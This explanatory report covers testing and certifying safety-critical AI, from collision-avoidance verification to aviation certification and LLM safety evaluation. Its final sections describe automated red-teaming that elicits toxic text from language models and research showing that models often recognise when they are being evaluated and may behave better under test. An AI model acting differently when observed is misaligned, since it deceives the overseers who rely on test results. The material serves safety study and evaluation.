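| Method | Share of failure range covered | Share of generated runs that failed |
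|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 98% | 69% |
| Cross-entropy method | 34% | 42% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.2% | 41% |

Adaptive stress testing scores badly on coverage because it looks for a single most likely failure. The F-16 fails about once in 9,000 plain runs, so the researchers could collect enough failures from such runs to check against. They could not do this with a much safer system, where the method would be most useful.

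Diffusion models can also overlook failures. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer first trained a single model on cases where another car approached an intersection from any of four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were much more common, so they dominated the training data and the model neglected the other directions. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction.

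### Proofs about neural networks

The lookup table for ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft, takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for existing avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. One version used 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

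But a network also gives answers for inputs between the table's entries, where nobody has checked them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, an algorithm that checks every input in a given range. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which of the two each unit was doing, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which standard software solves quickly, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one by one.

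Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive units. To prove a property, it searches for an input that violates the property. It starts with a trial solution in which some units break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when a unit has needed repair five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and the researchers found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

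The team checked ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks. Six held on every network tested. One of these six was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving this for 42 networks took about three and a half hours. Another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is far away, took 110 hours to check. The algorithm proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four.

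Reluplex also ran out of time on a property about a single network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team judged that behavior acceptable. In the remaining case, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input for which a network's advice differed from the original table's. The team planned to retrain that network.

These proofs concern the networks' outputs, not whether an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that Reluplex didn't strictly guarantee its results, because it rounded numbers in its calculations.

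Newer tools are much faster. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark in an annual verification competition, and the best tools now settle most questions about them within minutes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues reported on a further round, held in Lisbon, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Past rounds have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the questions about it concerned tiny changes to a given picture. The tools can fail on a much smaller network when a question covers a wide range of inputs, because many more units can switch between their two modes. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in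 every case.

### When the model is wrong

A precise estimate can still be badly wrong if the simulator or the disturbance model is inaccurate. In the earlier example, failure means a disturbance above 4.75. If the real standard deviation is 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, the failure probability is nearly eight times as high. Running more simulations with the wrong value would not reveal the error.

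The ACAS X tests show how much the choice of model matters. Lee and colleagues reproduced FAA figures comparing a late version of the system with TCAS II on three sets of simulated encounters. Near midair collisions fell by 17 percent on one set, 20 percent on another and 54 percent on the third. Each set contained between 100,000 and 75 million encounters, so chance explains very little of the difference, and most of it must come from the kinds of encounter in each set.

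Moss and colleagues acknowledged that their runway estimate depends heavily on the assumed approach angles and distances. They suggested learning these from recorded flights, and flying a sample of the safe test cases to compare the real detector with the simulated one.

In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) at MIT and NVIDIA combine the two kinds of test. Their method uses a cheap simulator to suggest failures, then corrects the simulator's predictions with a limited number of tests on the target system. In trials that included a four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many failures as other methods with the same number of target tests. However, it doesn't estimate how often those failures will happen in service.

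### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could never demonstrate such a rate for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same argument that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running several copies at once would shorten the test, but not by nearly enough to make it practical.

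Butler and Finelli also considered running several independently written programs and taking a vote. One can multiply the programs' modest failure rates to get a tiny one only if the programs fail independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the failures are independent would take as much testing as before.

Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, and importance sampling reduces the number needed. In the example above, it cut 100 million runs to 540, but only because the exact distribution of the disturbance was known, even for values that occur once in a million draws. Engineers rarely have enough data to check a real disturbance model that far into the tail, so they replace an impossible test of the system with an assumption about its surroundings that is just as hard to test.

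Many decisions don't require estimating a tiny probability. ACAS X is a backup for controllers and pilots, so the relevant measure is how much risk it removes once two aircraft are already close. In the simulated encounters that the FAA used, near midair collisions happened between about 2 in 10,000 and 4 in 100 times, often enough to measure with plain simulation. Comparing two systems on the same encounters also cancels some of the model's errors, but not all of them, as the spread from 17 to 54 percent shows.

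Proof avoids the sampling problem, but so far it has worked only for components much simpler than a whole aircraft or car. Finding failures is useful even when their probability is unknown. For example, the engineers working on the three-aircraft coordination problem knew it was worth fixing without knowing its exact probability.

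## What does Kochenderfer say AI needs before high-stakes use, and do aviation's methods carry over?

Kochenderfer wants developers to test AI systems in realistic simulations, let outsiders do some of the checking, and then deploy the systems gradually. Aviation's methods carry over fairly well to an AI system with one narrow job. They fit a general-purpose model less well, because nobody can list in advance what people will ask of it, and some people will try to make it fail.

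### His public statements, 2015 to 2026

Kochenderfer's October 2015 testimony to the US House aviation subcommittee was about drones, not AI, but it shows how he approaches a new technology. He said that risk depends on both the severity and the likelihood of a hazard. On severity, he said that most consumer drones weighed less than a third as much as a Canada goose. One drone would probably do less damage to an engine than the flock of geese that disabled a US Airways flight in 2009, though he knew of no tests. On likelihood, radar data showed that a drone had almost no chance of meeting an aircraft over large areas of the country, but a far higher chance in some places.

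Kochenderfer recommended altitude limits for drones that can fly above 400 feet, since most already had an altimeter and the limits would cost little. But firefighters might need to override the limits, and he thought it was too early to legislate how they would do so, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Ensuring Aviation Safety in the Era of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015).

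In an undated podcast interview with Intel, Kochenderfer said that anyone who claims to have cut a system's failure probability to zero is either lying or using a model that leaves things out. Engineers, users and regulators therefore have to agree on which dangers a system should handle. He said the collision avoidance team checked its encounter model by asking human experts to tell real encounters from computer-generated ones, and considered it a major milestone when the experts found the model's encounters convincing. He also said that only neural networks work for recognizing images or speech, but that more interpretable methods might be better for making the decisions that follow.

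In May 2025 Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that what counts as safe depends on the application. In aviation it means preventing collisions, whereas a chatbot should explain why flint makes sparks but not how to build a bomb. Simulation can support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It can't guarantee safety, because the simulator may have missed something. He praised the robotaxi company Waymo for starting in a few places, using what it learned there to improve its simulations, and then expanding.

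He worried mainly that people would become "prematurely dependent on these systems before they're properly understood". He argued that companies should want proper validation because a major accident can ruin them. That incentive is strong for carmakers, whose crashes make the news, but weaker when the harm is hard to trace, as when a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice.

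At an aerospace conference in January 2026, Kochenderfer said there were "no well-established methodologies to validate artificial intelligence", especially for larger autonomous aircraft in shared airspace. He had already co-written a textbook of such methods, so he presumably meant that none had become an accepted standard. Aerospace America also reported his view that regulators lack deep technical expertise at first and depend on universities and federally funded research centers. Companies know their own technology best, he said, but the engineers who build a system shouldn't be responsible for all of its validation. University researchers aren't necessarily independent either, since a company funded the study of the runway detector.

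In November 2026, when Stanford announced his CISAC appointment, Kochenderfer repeated his worry about premature reliance. He also told Stanford FSI that countries need to work out how to coordinate when AI-related security incidents occur. He suggested learning from aviation and nuclear technology, where shared standards and the exchange of safety information have helped, while also asking what needs to be different for AI.

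He didn't propose a specific scheme for such an exchange, but US aviation has one. Since 2007 airlines and other operators have pooled their safety data voluntarily, and more than 200 now take part, according to the FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026). The program removes identifying details and uses the data only to improve safety. Copying it for AI would be difficult because there are so few leading AI companies that removing their names might not hide who they are, and a detailed account of a security incident could help someone repeat it.

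### Certification of AI in aviation

Aviation regulators are still deciding how to certify systems that learn from data. ACAS X didn't settle the question, because its table comes from a model and penalties that engineers wrote down. In conventional certification, engineers break a system's requirements into smaller ones and show that the software meets each of them. A neural network's behavior depends on its training data, and engineers may be unable to specify that behavior fully in this way.

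In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee, G-34/WG-114, to deal with this. Its chairman, Mark Roboff, wrote in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that the committee was working to have a means of certifying AI ready by autumn 2022. He compared the task to licensing a pilot. Examiners rely on a pilot's training and a check ride, without studying the pilot's neurons, and regulators could similarly judge a network by its training data and test results. The comparison is imperfect because a network that passes the same test as a pilot may lack abilities that every human pilot has. An examiner can assume that a person who handles an engine failure well will also recognize a runway in unusual light.

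The committee has missed that date by years. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in SAE's numbering), in June 2026. It was still a draft in late October 2026, with a target of December 31, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The committee's two finished documents are a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and a taxonomy, which SAE International (2024) says is not intended to provide guidance. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

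The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has got further. It sorts AI that deals with people into three levels:

- **Level 1** helps a person.
- **Level 2** cooperates with a person and can act under human oversight.
- **Level 3** can operate with little or no human involvement at the time.

EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2. They apply to supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. So they don't yet cover a cockpit assistant built on a language model. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that in September 2026 EASA still had to respond to public comments and issue a second proposal applying the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) released draft guidance in June that adds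 reinforcement learning and Level 3.

Some of EASA's advice resembles Kochenderfer's. In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommended early talks with developers and monitoring after deployment. It also warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency planned to follow it with a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early. In June 2026, the FAA was still asking other countries to collaborate on a common framework for testing and verifying AI safety. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of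 a three-year research project, came out the same month and described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### The laboratory's work on newer AI

One way to use a neural network that nobody can fully verify is to check its answers during flight. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, did this for a system that works out an aircraft's position from camera images of a runway. Four of the five authors are at SISL and the other is at A³ by Airbus. The check works as follows:

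1. The network locates known points in the image, such as the runway's corners, and estimates how far off each one might be.
2. Software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those points.
3. It then works out where the points should appear from that position, and compares them with where the network put them.
4. If the mismatch is too large for the network's stated errors, the system rejects the result.

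Satellite navigation receivers use a similar check to spot a faulty satellite. The landing system needs it because a network can assign high confidence to a badly wrong output when an image is unlike its training data. In tests on a set of runway images, the check could detect and reject faulty outputs, but it can't catch every error. Four corners, for instance, give eight coordinates, and six numbers describe the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves only two spare coordinates for revealing a mistake. If the network misplaces all four corners in a way that fits some other possible position, the check accepts the result.

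The laboratory has also tested an AI "copilot" for emergencies. It runs on an iPad, searches checklists and manuals, and gives the pilot guidance within seconds. At the US Air Force Test Pilot School, 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affected pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures. They were still analyzing the results in January 2026 and planned to publish a paper, according to Stanford's announcement, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*.

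A trial of this size can show whether pilots find the assistant useful, but it is too small to show that dangerous advice is rare. Even if the assistant made no serious mistakes on its 24 flights, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about 12 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence.

Kochenderfer also has a project, supported by Schmidt Sciences, to build an automated framework for evaluating language models with adaptive stress testing, the laboratory's method of searching for likely failures. An earlier SISL system, ASTPrompter (2024), by Amelia Hardy, Houjun Liu, Kochenderfer and colleagues, uses this method to train one language model to write plausible prompts that make another produce toxic text. Other automated attacks often find gibberish that no ordinary user would type. ASTPrompter found plausible prompts that worked on all the models tested, which included GPT-2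 and TinyLlama, both tiny by current standards. However, it measured plausibility by the probability the tested model assigned to the text, which may not match what users type.

*BetterBench* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Hardy, Kochenderfer and colleagues, scored 24 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, against 46 criteria. It found that most didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether one model is safer than another or scored better by chance.

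### How far the analogy with aviation holds

To estimate a failure probability, a tester needs a rule for what counts as a failure and a probability for each situation the system may meet. The ACAS X developers had a definition of a near midair collision for the first and a radar-based encounter model for the second.

Failure is much harder to define for a general-purpose model. Whether an answer about chemistry is harmful may depend on who is asking and what they already know. The best reply is Kochenderfer's point that safety depends on the application. The cockpit assistant, for example, fails if it gives a procedure that contradicts the aircraft's manual.

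When there is no such reference, researchers often use another model to grade the answers, and the grader makes mistakes too. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The grader will then raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. People can recheck the flagged answers, but they would have to read a great many unflagged ones to find the failures the grader missed.

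The probabilities are less of a problem than they may seem, because a company that runs a chatbot has records of what people ask, much as radar records how aircraft meet. Both kinds of record contain few examples of the rarest cases. A bigger difference from aviation is that people keep finding new uses for a chatbot, so last year's requests may not predict next year's well.

In one respect, a language model is easier to analyze than an aircraft. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of that answer to a given prompt.

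Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this to calculate the minimum chance of a harmful answer. Their algorithm steers the model towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities those answers would have had without steering. If it found three, with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in a million, the chance of a harmful answer would be at least 7 in a million. This minimum holds however poor the search was, as long as the grader is right that those answers are harmful.

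But a minimum can only show that a model is dangerous. A regulator needs a maximum, which still takes many random samples when failures are rare. The result also applies only to a single prompt with fixed settings. In one of the team's examples, random sampling found no harmful answers at one setting of the model's randomness and four at a higher one.

Safety benchmarks usually try each prompt only once or a few times, but Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tries each one many times. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 1 percent of the time, three tries will miss the problem 97 percent of the time, while 300 tries will reveal it 95 percent of the time. Using about 90 prompts in 18 categories of risk, Broadwater found that models with similar scores after a few tries per prompt could have substantially different failure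 rates when sampled repeatedly.

Those rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting harm in real use, because the prompts came from a benchmark and gibberish counted as a failure. Broadwater also treated the answers as independent and acknowledged that this could make the estimates look more certain than they are.

Deliberate attacks are a more serious difficulty. Importance sampling gives little weight to a failure that rarely happens by chance, but an attacker can choose exactly the prompt that causes it. Attackers can also repeat a prompt, and if it produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. Testers can instead measure, for example, how often a skilled attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. Adaptive stress testing suits this because its tester already acts as an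 adversary and could stop penalizing unlikely inputs. But the result would depend on the tester's skill, and a real attacker might be more skilled.

Frequent updates are easier to handle, at least in principle. A new version of a model needs new tests, but rerunning automated tests is cheap compared with flying an aircraft. Trials with people take much longer to repeat. When Stanford announced the Learjet flights, the team already had a new version of its assistant that could talk and process images, so the flight results describe an older system. Gradual deployment is harder to arrange for a model than for a robotaxi. Waymo can keep its cars in one city, while a model released online can reach people everywhere on its first day unless the company restricts who can use it or what it can do.

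The hardest problem to solve with more testing is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not yet as well as people. If a model behaves better during tests, running more of them gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, but that rate will still be lower than the one in real use.

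The same problem arose when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. European regulators later added tests on real roads. Similarly, AI developers can use real requests as tests and monitor their systems after release, which is another reason for the small first deployments that Kochenderfer recommends. Checks during use, like the one in the landing system, also help because they examine each output. But they need something reliable to compare the output with, such as the shape of a runway, and most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing that definite.
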